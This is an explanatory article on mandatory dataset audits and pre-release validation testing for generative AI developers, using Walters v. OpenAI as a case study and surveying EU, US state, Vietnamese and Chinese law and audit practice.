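# Mandatory dataset audits and pre-release validation testing for AI developers

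## What dataset audits, validation testing and hallucinations are

Dataset audits and validation testing are two ways of checking a generative AI model, a program that produces text or images in response to a request. In a dataset audit, someone examines the data used to build the model. In validation testing, someone tries out the finished model before its release. Lawmakers and legal scholars have proposed making both compulsory, partly to reduce hallucinations, the plausible false statements that models present as fact. *Accuracy paradox* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2026) describes how European data protection authorities already treat accuracy, in training data and in output, as a main remedy for hallucinations.

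### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights organisation, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, a journalist on the foundation's board, used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to summarise the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the exchange from the chat log. Riehl first pasted in passages of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation and pasted only the document's web address. ChatGPT refused, with a message that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When Riehl entered the address again, the output included a summary of "the document", which was supposedly about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When he entered it a third time, the output named the treasurer as Mark Walters, a radio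 host and a friend of Riehl's.

None of it was true, and Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) lists the invented charges, which included spending the foundation's money on himself and manipulating its bank statements. ChatGPT also produced the full text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a case that does not exist, and gave it the case number of an unrelated lawsuit. Riehl established within about ninety minutes that the story was false, and he published none of it.

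Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025 the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the order, gives three grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had the real complaint and saw repeated warnings on the screen, could not have taken the output as fact. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it was at fault under the stricter test that applies to public figures. Third, he had admitted under questioning that the output had not harmed him.

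Of the court's grounds, negligence bears most directly on audits and tests. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a product it knew would make things up. The court answered that this would make a developer liable for every error, however much care it took. Walters needed evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher would have followed, but he offered none. OpenAI's expert testified without contradiction that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that a company of OpenAI's size in effect sets the industry standard by which the court then judges it. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, which supported neither side, had urged the judge to examine OpenAI's particular decisions in designing the product before release and supervising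 it afterwards. A compulsory audit or test would give courts a standard for judging such decisions that the industry had not set for itself.

Liability for false output is an alternative to compulsory checks, but *Walters* has not settled how far that liability extends. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* calls the ruling's grounds narrow because Riehl knew that ChatGPT fabricates information, which other users may not know. In July 2026 Google failed to end a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that a German court has held Google liable for false claims in its AI-written search summaries and that Google is contesting the ruling.

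### What a check could have caught

Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a knowledge cutoff of September 2021. The foundation filed its complaint twenty months after that cutoff, so no auditor could have found a false sentence about the lawsuit in the training data. There is also no sign that the model had picked up an old rumour, since Riehl searched online for embezzlement accusations against Walters and found nothing. An auditor could have reported on the data's coverage and warned that any answer about events after the cutoff was likely to be a guess. That information is useful, but OpenAI already knew it and had published it.

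A deliberate pre-release test might have done better. Nobody would have thought to ask about Mark Walters, and the accusation did not recur when Riehl and Walters re-entered the same words the next day. But a tester could have tried the general situation by giving the model a link it could not open and asking for a summary. On a single attempt, the model would have correctly refused and passed the test. It invented an answer only when Riehl entered the address a second time, so the tester would have had to persist within a conversation, repeat the exercise many times with different links, and count the failures.

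A line under the text box already warned that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people, so such a test would not have revealed an unknown problem. But the warning did not include a rate for how often the product invents the contents of a document it has not read. OpenAI's expert witness called it "nearly impossible" to predict every way a model might err. That is a fair objection to any promise to catch every falsehood in advance, but a much weaker one to measuring how often a known kind of failure occurs.

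### How developers build a generative model

AI developers begin by collecting data, mostly text from the web, along with books, computer code and licensed material. They then remove duplicates and unwanted pages. This is the natural point for a dataset audit, because the records of where the data came from are fresh and a bad source is still easy to drop.

The next step is pretraining. The model at this stage is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Software feeds it passages from the collection, compares its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjusts the numbers to make those words more probable. The resulting base model approximates the patterns of the training text, so one cannot look up a fact and its source in it as one could in a database. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that well-trained base models should still produce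 certain errors even when their training text contains none.

In post-training, developers shape how the base model answers by training it on example dialogues and adjusting it according to people's ratings of its responses. An audit confined to the web text would leave out these dialogues and ratings, which can matter a good deal for truthfulness. Li and colleagues argue that training on human ratings gives a model no incentive to be factual and can teach it to please.

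The developer then builds a product around the model. Written instructions, usually invisible to the user, set its manner and limits. A search tool may fetch current pages, and filters may block some requests or answers. Each of these can change how often the product states falsehoods. Riehl's version could not open links, so testing a later version that can would reveal little about his. Validation testing therefore belongs at the end, on the configuration that users will get. Developers also have good reason to test earlier versions, but the results may not hold for the final product. An audit of the training data does not cover the pages that a search tool fetches.

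### Dataset audits, validation testing and their neighbours

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit in general as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards. A dataset audit applies stated criteria to the origin, legal status, content, accuracy and coverage of the data used to build a model. The result depends largely on the criteria, so an auditor who checks only that every source has a licence may approve a dataset full of false statements.

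In writing on AI, "audit" often means an examination of a whole system. Verma and colleagues cite an audit by the news organisation ProPublica that revealed racial bias in COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system to predict reoffending. A dataset audit is narrower, and it also differs from documentation, which is the developer's own record of where the data came from and what happened to them. Auditors need these records and check them against evidence. Verma and colleagues report that many developers regard keeping such records as slow and optional, which leaves auditors with little to check.

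Validation testing means testing a finished model or product against stated requirements before release. It differs from benchmarking and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A benchmark for the failure in *Walters* might give chatbots five hundred unreadable links and rank them by how rarely they invent the contents. The ranking alone would not show whether the best of them was good enough. In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke a failure. A red-teamer would keep pressing, much as Riehl did, until the product fabricated something. That would prove that the failure can happen, but an attacker's success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will meet it. Validation testing needs a written requirement first, for example that the product declines to summarise a document it has not read in at least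 99 of 100 attempts. Benchmarks and red-teaming can both supply evidence on whether the product meets that requirement.

In machine learning, a "validation set" is a portion of the data that developers hold back from training and consult repeatedly while they build a model, to choose between settings or decide when to stop training. Despite the name, using it is not the same as pre-release validation testing. Because developers make these choices to improve the score on the validation set, that score tends to overstate the model's performance and cannot replace a final test on fresh questions.

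### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a generative model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues formalize the core of this definition by dividing all plausible outputs into valid outputs and errors. They define a model's error rate as the probability that its output is an error, and hallucinations as errors that contain at least one plausible falsehood.

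They also mention a common rival definition, under which a hallucination is any output without grounding in the training data or the prompt. If all the training data are true, every false statement is a hallucination under both definitions, because correct data cannot be the ground for a factual error. But real data contain mistakes, so a false statement can be grounded. If a model repeats a myth from a website in its training data, the rival definition does not count the statement as a hallucination, even though it is false. It does count a correct guess at a stranger's birthday, because the guess has no grounding.

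Some legal scholars define hallucination much more broadly. Li and colleagues include oversimplified, biased and flattering answers because these also mislead people. That is true, but the narrower definition is the workable one for a compulsory test, because an examiner can check a date against a record but has no comparable way to score an oversimplification.

Researchers separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt or documents the user supplied, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Kalai and colleagues give an example of each. DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the word was in the prompt. An open model, asked to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A tester can catch an intrinsic error using only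 the prompt, but needs a reliable record of the facts to catch an extrinsic one. The accusation against Walters was extrinsic because the model had never received the complaint. It would have been intrinsic if Riehl had pasted in the text and got the same answer.

When a model repeats a falsehood that was in its data, an auditor could in principle trace it to the source and remove it, but a falsehood the model invents has no such source. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, another suit that Quinn Emanuel describes, an AI summary in the search engine Bing combined accurate facts about an aerospace educator named Jeffery Battle and a convicted terrorist named Jeffrey Battle, as if they were the same man.

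A hallucination is also not a lie, which requires a speaker to believe a statement is false and make it to deceive. Nothing in the record of *Walters* suggests such a belief or intent. The distinction is not entirely clear, however, because researchers have found signals inside models that help predict whether an answer is correct. A model can therefore produce a false answer while its internal workings carry some indication of the error.

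Three harder cases test the definition:

- **A true statement with an invented source.** The statement itself may be correct, but the citation is a further claim, that a certain document exists and supports it, and this claim is false. The answer contains a hallucination. A tester who marks only the main statement will miss it.
- **An outdated fact.** A model that names a minister who has since left office is repeating what was once true. This is closer to a copied error than to an invention, and an auditor who looks at dates could foresee it. It is still false as a statement about today, so a tester has to fix the date for which answers must be right.
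- **Fiction that the user asked for.** A short story about an embezzling radio host is false throughout and is no hallucination, because the model does not present it as fact. If the model adds that the story rests on a real court case, and no such case exists, that addition is one.

The fiction case also shows how the technical meaning of hallucination differs from the legal one. The Georgia court considered what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have believed, whereas whether a statement is a hallucination depends on how the model presents it. The false summary is therefore still a hallucination, even though Riehl recognized that it was false.

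A model is hallucination-prone if it makes such statements at a material rate on a defined kind of question. ChatGPT summarised the pasted complaint correctly but invented the contents of the linked one, on the same day and for the same user. A single hallucination rate for the whole product would hide that difference.

### What "mandated" can mean

Laws that require audits or tests can impose very different duties. *AI Regulation*, an essay on American proposals, sorts such duties into disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. For dataset audits and validation testing, it is more useful to distinguish them by who does the checking and whether a bad result can stop a release.

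| Duty | Applied to the data | Applied to the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| To disclose | The developer publishes an account of its sources | The developer publishes its test results |
| To check oneself | The developer's staff audit the data | The developer's staff test the model |
| To submit to checks by others | An outside auditor inspects the data | An outside body tests the model |
| To meet a threshold | The developer may not use data with too many faults | The developer may not release a model with too high an error rate |

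Disclosure is the least demanding requirement for developers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that disclosure rules do not ensure that anyone verifies what companies publish, and that companies can comply without changing the conduct that caused concern.

Internal audits can find faults while they are still easy to repair. But outsiders do not regard them as credible, Verma and colleagues write, partly because organisations conduct them in different ways and seldom share the results. Outside checks address this concern. In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies already carry out conformity assessments, which examine whether certain high-risk AI systems meet legal requirements. However, an outside check does not necessarily block anything, because if the law requires only that an audit take place, a developer can comply even if the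 report is damning.

Only a threshold makes release depend on the result, and it needs the most precise drafting. Suppose a rule barred any chatbot that invents the contents of a document it hasn't read in more than 1% of attempts. ChatGPT would have passed the first time Riehl entered the link and failed the second time, so the drafters would have to decide which entry counts.

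## What the law requires of developers so far

By December 2026 the European Union, Vietnam and three American states had passed laws requiring AI developers to carry out checks or publish information. The laws differ in whether they require a review of the data, the finished model, or only the company's own procedures. The broadest is the EU's AI Act, which has one set of rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and another for general-purpose models, which can be adapted to many tasks and underlie products like ChatGPT.

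| Law | Object of the check | Who checks | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Data and finished system | Usually the developer; an outside body for some systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Data, through a public summary; model, through documentation | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
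| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | As above | As above |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Procedures | A third-party auditor, every year | Audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California, SB 53 | Procedures | The developer | 1 January 2026 | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | Procedures | The developer | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
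| California, AB 2013 | Data, through disclosure | The developer | 1 January 2026 | None of its own |
| Vietnam, AI law | Data and system, if high-risk | The developer, or an outside body for listed systems | 1 March 2026; later for existing systems | Left to government decree |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its parts take effect at different times. Its rules on data quality and accuracy do not yet apply to anyone, because they cover high-risk systems, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for those systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation. For the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and border control, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need an outside safety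 check under other EU law, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Article 10 is the nearest thing in the Act to a dataset audit. It applies to providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online edition of the text as amended, says a provider must consider where its training, validation and testing data came from, how its staff labelled and cleaned them, what it assumes they measure, which biases could harm people, and which gaps would prevent the system from complying. The data must also suit the system's intended purpose and adequately represent the people or situations it will deal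 with. They must be "free of errors and complete", but only "to the best extent possible".

Because of the qualifier, a provider whose data contain mistakes can still comply if it has done what was feasible to find and remove them. The Commission's summary, which appears above the article and has no legal force, omits the qualifier and describes the requirement as data free of errors. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include it either.

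Article 10 also does not define "error". In a credit-scoring system, an error might be a wrong income figure, which someone can check against a payslip. But if a web page repeats a medical myth and the provider copies the page exactly, the provider could argue that its dataset contains no error.

Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. This is close to validation testing, except that providers set the standard their own systems must meet. Article 10 refers to "validation" data, but this means data used for tuning, so that article does not itself require validation testing before release.

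The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires the system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but gives no figure. The provider must state the level and the metric in the instructions for use, and the Commission encourages the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until a standard specifies the metric, a company selling a tool that summarises job applications and ranks candidates could report how often its rankings agree with a recruiter's, but omit how often its summaries invent a previous employer.

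For most high-risk uses, nobody outside the company has to check any of this before release. Article 43(2), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, prescribes "internal control", or self-assessment, for seven of the eight areas in the third annex. The eighth is biometrics, which includes recognising people at a distance. In that area, a provider that has applied the relevant European standards may choose between internal control and assessment by an outside notified body, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43*.

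According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body starts by examining the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It is also entitled to see the training data if its task requires this, and it must run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory. For medical devices and other regulated products, the assessment under existing product law also covers the AI Act's requirements.

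Enforcement is stronger after release. The July amendments give the AI Office, a department of the Commission, sole supervision of most systems made by the same company as the model they are built on. Its officials may enter the company's premises, examine its books and data, and order it to give them access to the system. myctrl.tools' *Art. 10 Data and Data Governance*, a compliance guide, gives the maximum fine for breaching Article 10 as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The AI Office can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company delays submitting to an inspection or correcting a fault.

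### Does Article 10 reach a general chatbot?

Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. This test works for software that does one job but is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which developers sell for almost any use.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposes that high-risk uses count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. The whole system would then be high-risk. Excluding the uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

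A recruitment agency might use a general chatbot to rank applicants. Under the draft, the chatbot is high-risk if its developer advertises it for any office task and shows a manager sorting CVs with it. The developer would then have to meet Article 10's requirements for its data from December 2027.

The outcome changes if the developer rules out recruitment clearly and everywhere, and the agency builds a ranking service on the chatbot anyway. Under Article 25 the agency then becomes the provider, because it has changed the system's intended purpose. Article 10 makes it responsible for data it did not collect and has probably never seen. The July amendments require the original developer to give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk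 one, as it has in this example. The amended Act also requires a written agreement on information and access between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, but a developer that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign one.

Industry critics object that the draft would classify nearly every general-purpose model as high-risk, since such a model can attempt almost any task. Dantas replies in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that this misreads the draft, which classifies a system by how its provider presents it and whether the provider genuinely limits high-risk uses. A provider can therefore avoid the classification by limiting those uses.

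Dantas has the better reading of the text, but it may not help developers much. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, points out that many of them openly market their products for recruitment, legal research or decisions in the public sector. Unless developers change their marketing, many general chatbots would be high-risk systems under the draft guidelines. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

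Summarising a lawsuit for a journalist, as in Riehl's case, is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Articles 10 and 15 would not apply to a product sold only for that purpose. Under the draft, they might apply to ChatGPT, which is sold for general use, because another customer could use it to choose employees. Its data would then have to be suitable for choosing employees, which would do little to help a journalist asking about a lawsuit.

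### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act puts lighter duties on developers of the underlying models, and these duties already apply. Under the original timetable, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), they took effect on 2 August 2025, but the article on fines did not apply until a year later. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported the end of that delay. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

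The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. The AI Office can ask to see this documentation. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Both duties could reveal hallucination rates, but the article does not explicitly require developers to evaluate factual accuracy. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

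No such exemption applies to the public summary of training content, which every developer must publish using a template from the AI Office. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the template calls for a list of the websites that supplied the most data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary should make training data more transparent and help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) also mentions data protection, but accuracy is not among these aims.

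A reader might still learn something about accuracy from a summary, for instance that a site known for health myths was among a model's largest sources. But a list of websites does not show how many of the site's pages remained after filtering, or whether the developer corrected the myths in post-training. The Act also does not make the summary an audit. Under its preamble, the AI Office should monitor whether developers have met this duty, without checking each work in the training data for copyright compliance.

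The largest models come under Article 55 too. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the extra duties, which include evaluating the model, deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Testing the finished model is therefore compulsory, but it is aimed at systemic risks. The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers may use to show that they comply, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Falsehoods could fall under the last of these if a model used them to manipulate people on a large scale, but an ordinary wrong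 answer about a radio host would not.

### Illinois and its annual audit

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the state Senate passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws of this kind.

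The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The law doesn't cover a company that falls below either threshold, even if its models are unreliable.

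From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

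Every year the company must hire a third party to audit its compliance with these duties, starting on the same date or, if later, 90 days after the company first qualifies. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material departures and recommends improvements. In the report, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority, and describe its methods and the information it reviewed.

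Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show that they are competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, but may insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no copies.

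Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The company risks a penalty if it skips the audit or breaks its own framework. It can still release a model after a damning report, though the report would be useful evidence for the attorney general.

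DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. That description could mislead, because the statute requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and none of those requirements concerns factual accuracy or the content of training data. The Act mentions training data only when it defines a foundation model as one "trained on a broad data set". For each new model, a developer must publish details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Neither has to publish an error rate. The Act's ban on false statements covers only the developer's own statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with its framework.

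If a model invented court cases in a fifth of its answers to legal questions, an auditor who noticed could still report full compliance, because these errors fall far short of the Act's thresholds of fifty casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The result might differ if the company had set a limit on such errors in its framework, since the Act requires companies to follow their own frameworks. However, the Act gives companies no incentive to set that limit voluntarily.

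### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these two laws and Illinois's as versions of one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. Large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours for that notice, while California allows 15 days.

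Levi and colleagues list further differences, including a threshold of 100 casualties in New York, compared with 50 in California and Illinois. The New York figure comes from the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's.

The Illinois audit is the main remaining difference. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent in California or New York, where developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments but don't have to involve any. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from transparency to verification. That is right for catastrophic risk, but the audit changes nothing for false statements, which none of the three laws covers.

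### Training-data disclosure in California

Another California law, AB 2013, concerns training data. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to post a high-level summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to the public in the state, whether free or paid. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022 and has no revenue or computing threshold, so it covers far more companies than the frontier laws do. A developer that substantially modifies an existing system also has to publish a summary. Systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence are exempt.

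The summary must give the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number and types of data points, and when the developer collected the data. It must also say whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, how it cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data. The collection dates bear on hallucinations because a model's answers about later events can only be guesses. But the developer does not have to say how much of the material is true or whether anyone checked. The law provides for no inspection and sets no penalty of its own, so the state would have to enforce it through general consumer law.

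In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to suspend the law while the case proceeded. The trade-secret argument also matters for audits, because an auditor needs to see much more than the high-level summary the law requires. A rule that gives the details to an auditor bound by confidentiality would avoid some of the objection, since competitors would not see them.

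### Vietnam

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It broadly resembles the EU's. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk before putting them into use. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment before use, and their providers must manage the quality of training and testing data. An outside body must certify the conformity of systems on the prime minister's list. Providers of other high-risk systems may assess conformity themselves or hire such a body.

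Systems already operating when Vietnam's law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance. By then Vietnam will be applying its high-risk rules, while the EU's will not yet have taken effect. A general chatbot, however, fits most naturally in the medium tier, which covers systems that could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. The main duty in that tier is to disclose that the system is AI, which gives people no measure of how often its answers are wrong.

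### Is there a numerical limit on false statements?

None of these laws sets a specific threshold for accuracy or data quality. The EU requires "appropriate" accuracy, Vietnam's requirements on data quality are also general, and the American laws do not regulate the accuracy of answers. The EU and Illinois laws do refer to thresholds, but companies define them. Under Article 9 of the EU law, the provider of a high-risk system chooses the test thresholds. In Illinois, the developer decides at what point a model's capabilities could become catastrophic.

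The accuracy figure that Article 15 will require comes closest to an enforceable number. If a provider declared 97% accuracy on a defined kind of question and the AI Office measured 80%, the Office would have a specific discrepancy to pursue, although no law set the 97% figure. A provider can reduce the risk of such a discrepancy by declaring a lower figure or measuring something easier. European standards could limit that choice by prescribing how to measure accuracy for a given use. Under the July amendments, the Commission is to request standards for the high-risk rules "without undue delay".

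China already has official pass marks for samples of training data and model output, but they cover a broad list of safety risks, not only factual errors.

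## What a dataset audit examines and how it is carried out

An auditor first decides which data to examine. The auditor then traces where the data came from, scans their content, checks the labels people attached to them, measures coverage and duplication, looks for leaked test questions, and records faults and repairs. Researchers have carried out most of these steps on public datasets, and China has written several of them into a national standard with sample sizes and pass marks.

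### The Chinese standard and its legal force

China's GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services offered to the public. Two Chinese agencies issued the standard in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. The "T" marks it as recommended, so companies have no direct legal duty to follow it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

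A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has good reason to meet the standard because of the country's filing rules. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's safety and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The standard mainly targets these services, and its stated uses include filing, testing and evaluation. Regulators and outside evaluators may also use it as a reference.

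Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the drafting bodies, so companies that must pass the checks helped set them. Even so, CSET questions whether the stricter provisions can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

The table lists the main checks on data. The 5% limit for each source is in the body of the standard. The other figures come from an appendix of assessment methods marked "for reference".

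| Object of the check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | A random sample of unspecified size; the assessor reviews 10% of the company's records | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Each type of data (text, images, audio, video), by hand | 4,000 items | 96% qualified |
| Each type of data, by machine | 10% of the volume | 98% qualified |
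| Open-source datasets | 10% of the datasets | Licence respected or authorisation on file for every one |
| Data the company collected itself | 1,000 items, then 100 more | A collection record for every item; none of the 100 forbidden by its owner |
| Purchased data | 10% of the transaction records | A contract, the seller's commitments and a record of review for every one |
| Users' input | 10% of the data or 1,000 items | The user's authorisation for every item |
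| Personal information anywhere in the data | 4,000 items | Consent or another legal ground in every case |

The rules are much stricter about paperwork than about content. The text still passes if an assessor finds 160 prohibited passages among 4,000, but the check on purchases fails if one sampled purchase is missing its contract.

### Fixing the scope and version

Developers usually filter a collection, remove duplicates and mix it with other collections before training, so several versions of "the training data" may exist. The auditor needs an inventory of the datasets used to train the model, with their dates, sizes and shares of the mix, and the programs that filtered them. Developers can also compute a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprint in the training records differs from that of the file the auditor received, the auditor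 is not examining the data used in training.

Some datasets change even when nobody edits them. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, consists of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Site owners delete or replace some of these images over time, so two developers who download them a year apart will get different collections. The auditor therefore has to examine the copy the developer downloaded as well as the public list of links.

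An auditor can start with the dataset's documentation. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with answers to standard questions about why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it, how they distribute it and who maintains it.

The idea spread widely, but many datasets still have poor documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards, a shorter kind of datasheet, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded.

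### Tracing provenance and licences

For each sampled item, the auditor tries to establish where it came from and on what terms the developer could use it. GB/T 45652, a companion to the Chinese standard, shows what records this requires. Under the 2024 draft, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), developers record a source for every sample, which may be a web address, the name of the dataset and the organisation that supplied it, or the identity number of the user who typed it. They also keep contracts and authorisations. An assessor then draws samples and checks whether they match the recorded addresses. China issued the final version in April 2025, but by November CSET had not found a public copy.

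GB/T 45654 relies on similar evidence. For data the company gathered itself, the assessor looks for timestamps and source records, then checks a further 100 items for material whose owners had forbidden collection. Website owners often forbid it through robots.txt, a file that lists what automated programs may copy. To train on purchased data, the company needs a contract and the seller's assurance of the data's source, quality and safety, backed by supporting documents.

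The standard allows the use of personal information with consent or on other grounds in Chinese law. Consent looks almost impossible to obtain for text from the open web, because so many pages name people. But China's privacy law permits reasonable use of information that people have already made public, so how much web text can pass depends on how broadly assessors interpret that exception.

Licences on public datasets are often missing or wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their original creators. The group found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets and that the error rate exceeded 50% (Longpre, Mahari et al., *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). The researchers then searched for the missing licences themselves and reduced the share without a known licence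 to about 30%. Auditors can recover much of the missing information, but they have to read papers, web pages and licence texts for each dataset.

Those figures are for 2023, and the group has since found a problem that corrected labels would not solve. The group's *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) examined almost 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. If a researcher transcribes videos whose owners forbid commercial use and releases the transcripts under a permissive licence, an auditor who reads only that licence will approve them. The auditor therefore has to trace the transcripts back to the videos.

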